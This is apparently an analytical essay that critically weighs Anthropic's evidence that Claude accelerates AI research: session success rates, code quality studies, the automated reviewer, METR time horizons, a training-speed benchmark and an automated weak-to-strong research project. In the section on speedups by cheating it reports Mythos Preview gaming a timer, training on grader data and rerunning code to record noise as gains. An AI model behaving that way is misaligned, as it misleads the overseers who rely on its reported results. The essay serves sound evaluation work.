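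Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview with 18 people and the same 50% cut-off. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so with three months of improvements to the tools around it. With earlier models, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic talked with respondents about what the question meant. It held no such conversations this time, but suspected they would have had the same effect. Even at face value, a large majority of the group did not expect Mythos Preview to replace their most junior colleagues soon, while the Slack poll from the same period gave a fourfold gain in output. The two results are compatible, since a tool can multiply a person's output without replacing them. About 13 of the 18 thought Mythos Preview could manage a day-long task by itself, with the sort of ambiguity they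 would leave to a junior colleague, but only about two thought it understood the priorities of the team and the company as well as that colleague would.

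## Records of Claude's everyday engineering work

Transcripts of Claude Code sessions record what the person asked for, what Claude did and how the person reacted, whereas the staff poll relied on people's impressions of their week. Anthropic calculated from its employees' sessions that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from about 26% in November 2025.

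Favaro and Clark treat this rise as their main evidence that Claude writes code that works. They also describe two large jobs Claude did for Anthropic's engineers and say that Claude now reviews code as well as writing it.

### How Anthropic counts a success

Anthropic sorts sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended work. A task is open-ended if it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude judge, a separate Claude model that grades the work, counts the session as a success if Claude "clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections". According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used an earlier version of these data, Claude also does the sorting.

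Under this definition, a session doesn't count if Claude reaches the right answer only after the engineer points out a mistake. Some corrections may not be Claude's fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users in general, Anthropic found that 5% came from people who had changed their requirements halfway through. If the judge treats such changes as corrections, no model can score 100%.

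The figures for trivial tasks suggest that the practical maximum is below 100%. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article that reads values off the essay's chart, puts success on trivial tasks at under 80% in September 2025 and about 90% in May 2026. By then, Claude was very probably capable of more than 90% of trivial tasks. If 90% is close to the highest realistic score, Claude's success rate on open-ended work was only about 14 points below that maximum.

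But under this definition, a session can count as a success even if the code breaks a week later. The judge may also treat an engineer's silence as a sign of success. When METR used a language model to judge success in its own staff's Claude Code transcripts, the model tended to rate a task as successful if the person left without complaining. It also missed cases in which someone undid the work in a later session or started again from scratch. Anthropic's judge may be better than METR's, but the essay does not report how often the judge's verdicts match those of the engineers who ran the sessions.

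Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people with at least intermediate expertise in their task had at least partial success 91% to 92% of the time. They had "verified" success only 28% to 33% of the time, because that required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or a commit that matched the request. The essay's measure is stricter than partial success and looser than verified success. Its 76% is therefore of little use for comparison with other success rates, and the change over time is more informative.

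Another problem is that the judge comes from the same family of models as the agent. If both misinterpret a task in the same way, the judge will miss the mistake. It may also give higher scores to solutions that resemble its own. A constant bias would raise every month's figure but leave the trend roughly the same. The trend would be less reliable if Anthropic changed the judge partway through, or if newer models got better at describing their work persuasively.

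### Other reasons for the rise

Favaro and Clark note that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. If half of the open-ended sessions were short investigations with a 90% success rate and half were long projects with a 30% success rate, the overall rate would be 60%. If staff then started to use Claude for four investigations to every project, the overall rate would rise to 78% with no change in the model.

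Engineers who have watched Claude fail at some kind of problem may also stop giving it such problems, and those failures then no longer appear in the record. As METR points out, people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so a high success rate in transcripts is weak evidence of how well it would do on the tasks they keep for themselves.

People give better models harder work. According to Anthropic, the estimated market value of the average session among Claude Code users in general rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the same period. If Anthropic's staff also began giving Claude harder tasks, their success rate understates how much Claude improved.

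People also get better at giving instructions, but this probably explains only a small part of the rise. In the same study, moving from novice to intermediate or above added 13 to 18 points to verified success and about 15 to partial success, and further expertise added little. Few of Anthropic's engineers can have been novices in November 2025.

The earlier internal data also suggest that Claude itself improved. Anthropic reported that success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users' growing experience with the tool does not obviously explain that fall, because experienced users in general interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They let it run without approving each step, then intervene when something looks wrong.

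So most of the 50 points probably reflects better models. But the three-quarters success rate covers only problems that engineers chose to give Claude, with an engineer present to explain them, so it doesn't show that Claude can solve the same share of all open-ended engineering problems.

### The crashing training jobs

Favaro and Clark give one example of an open-ended task. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of model-training jobs. The cause could have been in the new software, the machines, the network or the jobs' settings. An engineer gave Claude a little background text and access to the cluster of computers running the jobs.

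Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. Environment settings are values that a program reads from its surroundings, such as how much detail to write to its log. Testing them one by one is slow, but changing several at once wouldn't show which one stopped the crashes. Claude narrowed the cause to one obscure debugging flag, an option meant to help engineers find faults. It then reproduced the crash reliably, which is good evidence that the flag was the cause, and confirmed a fix.

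This took about two hours. Favaro and Clark write that it would normally take two to three days of work, but they don't say who made this estimate. Anthropic could directly observe the two hours, the crashes and the fix.

The task was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but the goal was clear and progress was easy to check, since a job either crashes or keeps running. Claude could try one setting after another and get a definite answer each time. Many open-ended problems lack such clear feedback. An engineer who redesigns a codebase to make it easier to extend may not find out for months whether the redesign worked.

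It is also a single case, which Anthropic presumably chose because it went well. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a broader view of similar work. Sachin Malhotra, an engineer at the company, describes how Claude became the first responder when the system that builds and tests new code fails. In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag (a switch for part of a program) that someone had turned on that morning, and found that it was safe to turn off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed to Malhotra that the error rate was back to normal.

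The median time between the opening of an incident and Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes. At its quickest, Claude has identified the root cause in four minutes or less. Malhotra writes that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but he gives no figure for how often it is wrong. The median therefore doesn't show how soon engineers have the correct answer.

Claude's speed also depends on earlier human work. For one kind of bug, it follows a 617-line guide that covers every step of Malhotra's usual investigation. He made the guide by working through an incident with Claude and then having it write down the method. After each incident, Claude adds the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering to a shared file, which it reads before the next investigation. One entry describes a mistake Malhotra made when he theorised from a configuration file before looking at the data.

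### The 800 fixes

The essay's other example is a set of more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface. Those errors fell a thousandfold. Both figures are counts, but the engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

The thousandfold fall is hard to interpret because Favaro and Clark don't say how common the errors were to begin with. A fall from a million errors a day to a thousand would matter to far more customers than a fall from a thousand to one. The figure also doesn't cover other classes of error.

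Four years of work is roughly 900 working days, so the engineer's estimate allows a little over a day per fix. That is reasonable for bugs in code somebody else wrote. As Favaro and Clark say, such work is slow because people struggle to keep that much unfamiliar material in mind. But someone who had made a hundred similar fixes would probably make the next hundred faster, or write a program to handle the repetitive ones.

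A person might also have stopped early. Cutting errors by a factor of a thousand means removing 99.9% of them, including those with rare causes. If most of the errors came from a few causes, as often happens, an engineer could have removed 90% of them in a small part of the four years and then moved on. No sensible manager would have ordered all of Claude's work to be done by hand, which is what the four-year estimate covers.

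### How uncertain such time savings are

METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts and estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its staff. The analysis shows how much such estimates depend on the method. To find the time people spent with AI, METR added up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting each window only once even if someone ran several sessions at the same time. A language model then read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. METR told it to allow no time for failed work, for setting up agents or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

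METR could check the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and another estimated eight from the resulting code changes and issue reports. On average, the model's estimate was within two to three times the human figure, and it was usually too high. The human figures were also guesses, since nobody had timed the same tasks done by hand. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, all gave lower figures than the model.

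Errors of that size would considerably change the estimated speedup for the crashing jobs. Two to three working days is 16 to 24 hours, so finishing in two hours is 8 to 12 times faster. If the estimate was too high by a factor of two to three, a person would have needed about 5 to 12 hours, and the speedup would be roughly 3 to 6 times. The same range of error in either direction would put the time estimate for the 800 fixes anywhere from 16 months to 12 years.

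The other half of the ratio is also uncertain, because the two hours in the crash example could be Claude's working time or the engineer's. If the engineer did something else while Claude tested settings, the saving in the engineer's time was larger. The highest ratio in METR's data was 196, from a session in which the user asked Claude to evaluate 23 software tools. The user sent only two messages and spent about four minutes on work that the model estimated at 13 hours.

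Running agents in parallel has a similar effect. The person at the top of METR's range, with savings of 11.6 times, averaged more than two main agents working at once. The other six averaged between one and one and a half, and their savings ranged from 2.1 to 6.3 times.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved may not mean a gain in useful output. For the one METR employee whose code changes were checked in this way, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work he would not have done without it. The 800 fixes would not have been made without AI either, so they did not free four years of anybody's time for other work.

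### The quality of Claude's code

Favaro and Clark say that good code has to work and that another engineer has to be able to understand it and build on it. They rely on the session data for the first requirement and on staff opinion for the second. Many employees believe Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though Anthropic says there isn't full consensus. The company expects Claude's code to be better than human code within the year.

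These opinions come from expert programmers who work with the code every day, but Anthropic doesn't say how many hold them. The comparison is also hard to make from memory, because by mid-2026 the staff wrote little code by hand and so had few recent examples of human code to compare with Claude's.

The company's October study found that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written and handwritten code at similar rates. This seems to support the claim of parity, though the reasons for those changes could still differ. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or removed it and what that commit was for.

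Overall, agents' lines were changed at an estimated 11% higher rate than human lines, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher). Corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, were 49% more frequent in agents' lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' code also triggered about one and a half times as many serious security warnings per line as human code.

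The difference is meaningful but fairly small in absolute terms, and the 49% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5% to 112%. Xia and Miller identified agents' commits by their signatures, so some of the code they counted as human may have been written by a model without being labeled, which would make the true gap larger. The study also combines several companies' agents over a year of rapid progress, so it is stronger evidence against AI-written code having matched human code throughout that year than against it doing so at Anthropic in mid-2026.

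Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a more favourable result on one measure in older data, which covered pull requests in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers had reversed 10.5% of Claude Code's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those by people. The data included only 267 merged changes from Claude Code, so a substantial difference in either direction remains possible.

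Kraishan also found suspicious security patterns, such as passwords written directly into the code, in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. But Claude Code's typical pull request was far larger, at 495 changed lines against 52, and the difference per line was negligible. Reversals are also a crude test of quality, because a team can keep a change and repair it, as many of the teams in Xia and Miller's study did.

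### The automated reviewer

At most software companies, a second engineer reads a change before it enters the shared codebase. Anthropic now has Claude read proposed changes as well, and it released a version of this reviewer to customers in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The results appear as comments on the pull request. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs a customer $15 to $25.

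In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change to a working service as critical. The change looked routine, but it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The engineer fixed the problem before merging and said they would not have caught it on their own.

With the reviewer in place, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Changes therefore get more attention than before, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the comments prevented.

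According to the essay, Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users if it had run on every change. These bugs had already got past the company's engineers and tests, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. Favaro and Clark add that the people who wrote the code are among the best in the world at building such systems.

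The sample included only bugs that people had missed, so the result does not show that Claude reviews code better than people do. A fair comparison would also include bugs that human reviewers catch and Claude overlooks. The analysis also does not show that a third of the incidents would have been avoided, since someone would still have had to read Claude's comment, believe it and fix the problem.

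The essay doesn't give a rate of false alarms either, and a reviewer that objected to every line would catch every bug but be useless. In an account published by O'Reilly, Cat Wu of Anthropic says her team plotted how many bugs the reviewer found at different levels of effort and chose the heaviest version. A more thorough search often produces more false alarms, so the one-third figure would be more informative if Anthropic had published the false-alarm rate with it.

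Anthropic separately reported in March that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Changes of more than 1,000 lines drew 7.5 findings on average, so by this measure fewer than one in 13 such changes would get an incorrect finding. That is impressive if engineers mark every mistake, but a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The error rate also excludes correct but trivial comments, which still take time to read.

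A bug introduced on 26 March 2026 shows what the reviewer could miss. Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A coding mistake made it keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

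Anthropic then ran its reviewer on the faulty pull requests again. With access to all the relevant codebases, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. So the share of past bugs a retrospective analysis catches depends on the model and how much surrounding code it can read. The essay's figure of a third may already be too low for newer models. But it may be too high for Claude's own mistakes, because the model that reviews the code could overlook the same problems as the model that wrote it.

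### Why human review became a bottleneck

The automated reviewer cannot approve a change. Malhotra confirms that every pull request at Anthropic still has a named human owner and that every change needs approval. People therefore have to review far more code than before, and reading code has not sped up as much as writing it. If an engineer used to spend 10% of her week on reviews and her colleagues' output grew eightfold, reviewing their code with the same care would take 80% of her week.

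Reviewing an agent's code can also be harder than reviewing a colleague's. Someone who writes a function by hand has usually thought about each part of it, but someone who asks Claude for it may have only skimmed the result, so the reviewer could be the first person to think it through. Long changes make this worse. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for other companies' agents, and he suggests the size of Claude Code's pull requests as a plausible reason.

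Favaro and Clark call the bottleneck at Anthropic a sign of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. They expect the bottleneck to get worse. Once Claude's code is as good as human code, they write, people will stop writing code and only review it, and human review will hold back AI development if it can't keep up. Anthropic could remove the limit by letting Claude approve changes, but then no person would have to look at the code before it went into use.

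Other projects already show signs of overloaded reviewers. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined why developers rejected 306 bug fixes by AI agents. Long inactivity accounted for 17.3% of the rejections and incorrect fixes for only 5.6%. Some of the inactive fixes may have been bad and nobody bothered to criticise them, but many seem to have failed because nobody dealt with them.

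Merged changes don't always get close attention either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at changes in which agents reorganised existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new code-quality warnings. Some also introduced security warnings, and developers merged these without visibly discussing security.

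Xia and Miller found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's pull requests merged without review, agents' code was changed about 6% more often relative to human code. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so the missing reviews may not be the cause. In the same projects, a 10-point rise in the share of code written by agents was associated with about 9% higher odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction. People therefore seem to spend some of the time that agents save on later corrections, which neither a count of merged lines nor a session success rate would measure.

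## Repeated tests with a fixed goal

The success rate in everyday sessions can change because engineers give Claude different work, even if the model stays the same. A repeated test avoids this by giving each new model the same task and measure of success, so a higher score has to come from the model or the tools around it. But such tests mostly cover work that people can specify completely and check automatically.

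Anthropic's essay cites three public tests and one of the company's own. The company's own test is the closest to AI development, because Claude has to speed up the training of a small model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's test results in terms of how long tasks take people. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Since the paper, Opus 4.6 has reached a horizon of 12 hours.

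The 12 hours therefore measure difficulty, and Claude usually needs much less time. The figure also doesn't mean that Claude has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

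The professionals were also new to each task. An engineer who already knows the code would often be faster, so a task that takes METR's testers 12 hours may take Anthropic's staff much less time.

### How precise the horizons are

The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Mythos Preview, The Decoder reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also found that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the 50% horizons of recent models.

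The long-run trend is more reliable than any single value. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a factor-of-two error in one model hardly changes the slope. It is harder to tell whether growth has sped up, as the essay claims. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for Opus 3 to 90 minutes for Sonnet 3.7, about four and a half doublings in a year. It then rose to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, only three doublings in the next year, so on these three models alone, growth slowed.

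A statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), offers a possible explanation. It used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the first year's four and a half doublings fall in that easy range, which leaves about one and a half harder doublings, compared with three in the second year. This is a rough calculation, but it fits the essay's claim better than the raw figures do.

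### Newer results and real work

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Favaro and Clark had written in June that tasks lasting days could come into range that year if the trend held, and those tasks did come into range.

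The models did much worse on the update's tasks that depend on judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter in companies' real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, and the companies may define success differently. But some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and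 come with clear instructions. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and when it grades their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

Even an exact horizon would not show how much faster researchers work. One of the measure's main authors at METR explains that calculating the speedup would require knowing how much time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts by hand. A model with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its failures could be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

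### SWE-bench, CORE-Bench and saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Favaro and Clark point out that the practical maximum is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or impossible to solve. They consider both SWE-bench and CORE-Bench saturated. Models fix real bugs in SWE-bench and reproduce published results in CORE-Bench.

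A model can score high on SWE-bench overall and still fail many of the hardest problems. For its Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic picked out 45 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. Opus 4.6 solved 21 of them on average, about as many as Opus 4.5. Despite that similar result, models kept improving on SWE-bench as a whole, where Mythos Preview later beat Opus 4.6 by a wide margin.

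The bugs come from public projects, so a model may have seen the fixes during training. Anthropic checked for this by filtering out problems whose answers the models might have memorised. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of that model's results, reports that Mythos Preview kept its lead at every setting of the filter, so memorisation doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

Reproduction, the skill CORE-Bench measures, is useful in AI research because anyone building on a published method first has to get it working. But the original researchers have already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written the code. Favaro and Clark call reproduction a prerequisite for original research, and a saturated CORE-Bench is evidence only that models meet that prerequisite. A saturated benchmark also can't measure further improvement.

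### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic's own test has no maximum score. Claude receives working code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to the Opus 4.6 card, the training uses only a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor. For comparison with human work, Anthropic uses an expert's reference solution that runs four times as fast as the original, which it takes to represent four to eight hours of work.

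The essay gives only the first and last results, about 3 times for Opus 4 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card adds the results for the two models in between.

| Solution | Date | Average speedup | Doublings of speed | Time for a job that used to take an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3× | 1.6 | 20 min |
| Expert's reference solution | | 4× | 2.0 | 15 min |
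| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 4.0 | 3 min 38 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 5.1 | 1 min 46 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9× | 5.7 | 1 min 9 s |

Doublings measure the progress better than multiples do, because each doubling halves the running time. The rise from 3 to 16.5 times was about 2.5 doublings, compared with about 1.7 for the rise from 16.5 to 52 times, even though the later rise looks larger. The last step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, saved another 37 seconds of the original hour, while the expert's solution saved 45 minutes.

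But later doublings are usually harder, since programmers tend to fix the most obvious waste first. In another test in the same suite, Claude speeds up a kernel, a small piece of code that performs one heavy calculation. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about one hour to reach a fourfold speedup, eight hours to reach 200 times and 40 hours to reach 300 times. The expert would therefore make more than five and a half doublings in the seven hours after the fourfold speedup, but little more than half a doubling in the 32 hours after that. So the slower growth in the later rows of the table does not mean that Claude's skill was growing more slowly.

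### Why training did not become 52 times faster

Favaro and Clark warn that the 52-fold figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the code repeats the same calculation 50 times when once would be enough, a programmer who notices can make it almost 50 times faster, but nobody could speed up already efficient code that much.

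A fourfold speedup represents about an hour's work in the kernel test and four to eight hours' work on the training code. The speedup reached on one piece of code is therefore a poor guide to the skill needed to reach the same speedup on another.

A company that spends billions on computing has strong reasons to remove waste from its training code. If 20% of the running time of a large training run is still avoidable, better code could speed up the run by a factor of 1.25 at most. That would save a great deal of money, but it is less than half a doubling in speed. A frontier training run also uses thousands of specialised chips that have to exchange data and sometimes fail, and a test on a CPU involves none of these problems.

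For these reasons, Favaro and Clark prefer to compare the models with one another and with the expert, since all of them started from the same code. This is sound as long as the tools around the model also stay the same. On the kernel test, Opus 4.6 reached 190 times with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times with an experimental set. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reached 399 times with the standard tools. Changing the tools can therefore matter as much as changing the model. Opus 4.5 had also scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.6, reaching 252 times with the standard tools. The kernel scores are each model's best attempt, which depends partly on luck, while the training scores are averages and should be steadier.

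### Speedups by cheating

A model that keeps trying to improve one number may find ways to do so without improving the code. On the training test, Mythos Preview found that one function ran outside the timed part of the program. In some attempts it moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. On a forecasting test in the same suite, it found the data the grader would use and trained its model on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded these attempts from the scores, so such tricks inflate the 52-fold average only if its checks missed some.

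Something similar happened in ordinary work, when an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster. After finishing the real improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which timed identical code again to try to get a lucky result. The code typically took 7.58 microseconds, and it recorded one run of 7.473 as a new best, though the 1.4% difference was noise. In a real project, somebody has to notice such false improvements, which takes up part of the time Claude saves.

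### How far Claude is superhuman

Favaro and Clark call Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, where someone has already set the experiment and Claude only has to make its steps more efficient. They write that less than a year earlier it was "super helpful". The dates support this if "superhuman" means better than what an expert achieves in about a day. Opus 4 was below that level in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached four times that level by November.

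But the human side of the comparison is a single reference solution, and the expert who wrote it may have stopped at a fourfold speedup because that was enough for a benchmark. The essay has no results for people who had a week, or for a team of specialists competing for the best time. A good performance engineer would probably get well past fourfold with more time. Mythos Preview may still be better than the best people at this task, and it is very likely faster, but the test doesn't establish how much better.

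Claude's advantage also doesn't extend to every task with a fixed goal. In another test from the suite, the model has to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, for an unfamiliar programming language. It gets a full specification and a set of test cases. Mythos Preview passed 77% of the complex cases, short of the 90% threshold Anthropic set for 40 hours of expert work. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic says the model exceeds top human performance thresholds on all the tasks in the suite, which the compiler result contradicts.

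Anthropic built the suite to rule out dangerous abilities. A model that failed lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research substantially. Passing shows only that a model may have those skills, and after models began to pass most of the tests, Anthropic said it would discontinue the suite. It ran the suite again on Mythos Preview to compare it with earlier models. Despite the 52-fold result, Anthropic concluded from daily use, in the same card, that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

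An outside partner tested an early version of Mythos Preview on a task nearer to real research. The model had to improve a machine-learning system for which the researchers had already found five key insights that they hadn't published. It rediscovered four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those four ideas. Anthropic notes that this task, too, had a clear measure of success and fairly quick feedback, so it may have been unusually easy to automate. Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight partly because it ran out of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions.

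## The research project that Claude agents ran themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a problem its researchers had not solved, unlike the outside partner's test of Mythos Preview, where the researchers already knew the five insights it was supposed to find. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a question from AI safety and a way to score their answers. The agents scored 0.97, where 1 is the practical maximum. Two researchers had scored 0.23 after working on the same problem for a week.

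Favaro and Clark call this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The project was open-ended because the agents had to find the method, but their goal was as fixed as it is when Claude has to make training code run faster.

### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no person could check reliably. They had no such model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the smarter-than-human one.

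First, the researchers train the weak model on correct answers and measure how well it does. Its result is the floor. The weak model then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They also train a separate copy of the strong model on correct answers, and the result of that copy is the ceiling. The score, called "performance gap recovered", is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the strong model covers when it has only the weak model's labels:

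performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap means getting 64.6% right, and recovering 97% means getting 79.4% right. If the strong model does worse than the weak model that taught it, the score is negative.

Burns and colleagues reason that a student model can do better than its teacher because a strong model already knows a great deal before this training starts, so the weak labels only have to draw that knowledge out. But the strong model may instead learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much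 poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues used this harder kind of task, in which the model sees two answers and has to pick the better one.

### How the agents worked

The weak model had half a billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and the strong one had four billion, both tiny by current standards. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

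Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace. It had code for the methods the researchers had already tried, a forum where it could read and post findings, and a shared store for code. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent could send its model's predictions to a remote server for scoring any number of times.

The agents decided for themselves how to proceed. They typically proposed a hypothesis, tested it with a small experiment, and committed to a full training run only if the hypothesis held up. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had made the agents follow a fixed sequence, from idea to plan to code to experiment. The agents did worse under that sequence because they rushed into full experiments before checking the assumption behind them.

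Some of the resulting methods are simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the strong model on the half of the examples about which the weak teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.93, relies on a good judge picking the same answer whichever of the two it sees first. An agent can measure this consistency without knowing the correct answer, so it could adjust the strong model until the model's choices were consistent and confident. Wen and colleagues could still follow the agents' ideas, and understanding and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have taken.

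People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as looking at the strong model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. Anthropic's essay says that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". If a few vague suggestions raised the score from 0.7 to 0.97, that role was quite important. But Wen and colleagues ran only one team of nine with suggestions and one without, so some of the difference may be luck.

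### How fair the comparison with people is

The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour. The two researchers spent seven days. If they worked eight hours a day, their combined total was 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The larger problem is that the researchers had a different task. They tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent their own and could start from the researchers' code. So 0.23 measures how well existing methods work with careful tuning, not what two good researchers could have invented in a week. With 800 hours and as many experiments as the agents ran, people might have done far better, although their time would have cost much more than $18,000.

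Unlimited scoring also helped the agents. Training involves some randomness, so training the same model many times and keeping the best result raises the score without improving the method. Some agents did this, and even used the highest-scoring model to train the next one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect become data for choosing between methods.

The results on other tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two methods that the agents had developed for chat answers to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, changing only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline for code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. So most of the improvement on the original task was probably real, but a method that does well on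 one task can fail on another.

### The trial on a production model

Favaro and Clark say that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. They are referring to a single trial, in which the researchers used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's systems. The method improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise.

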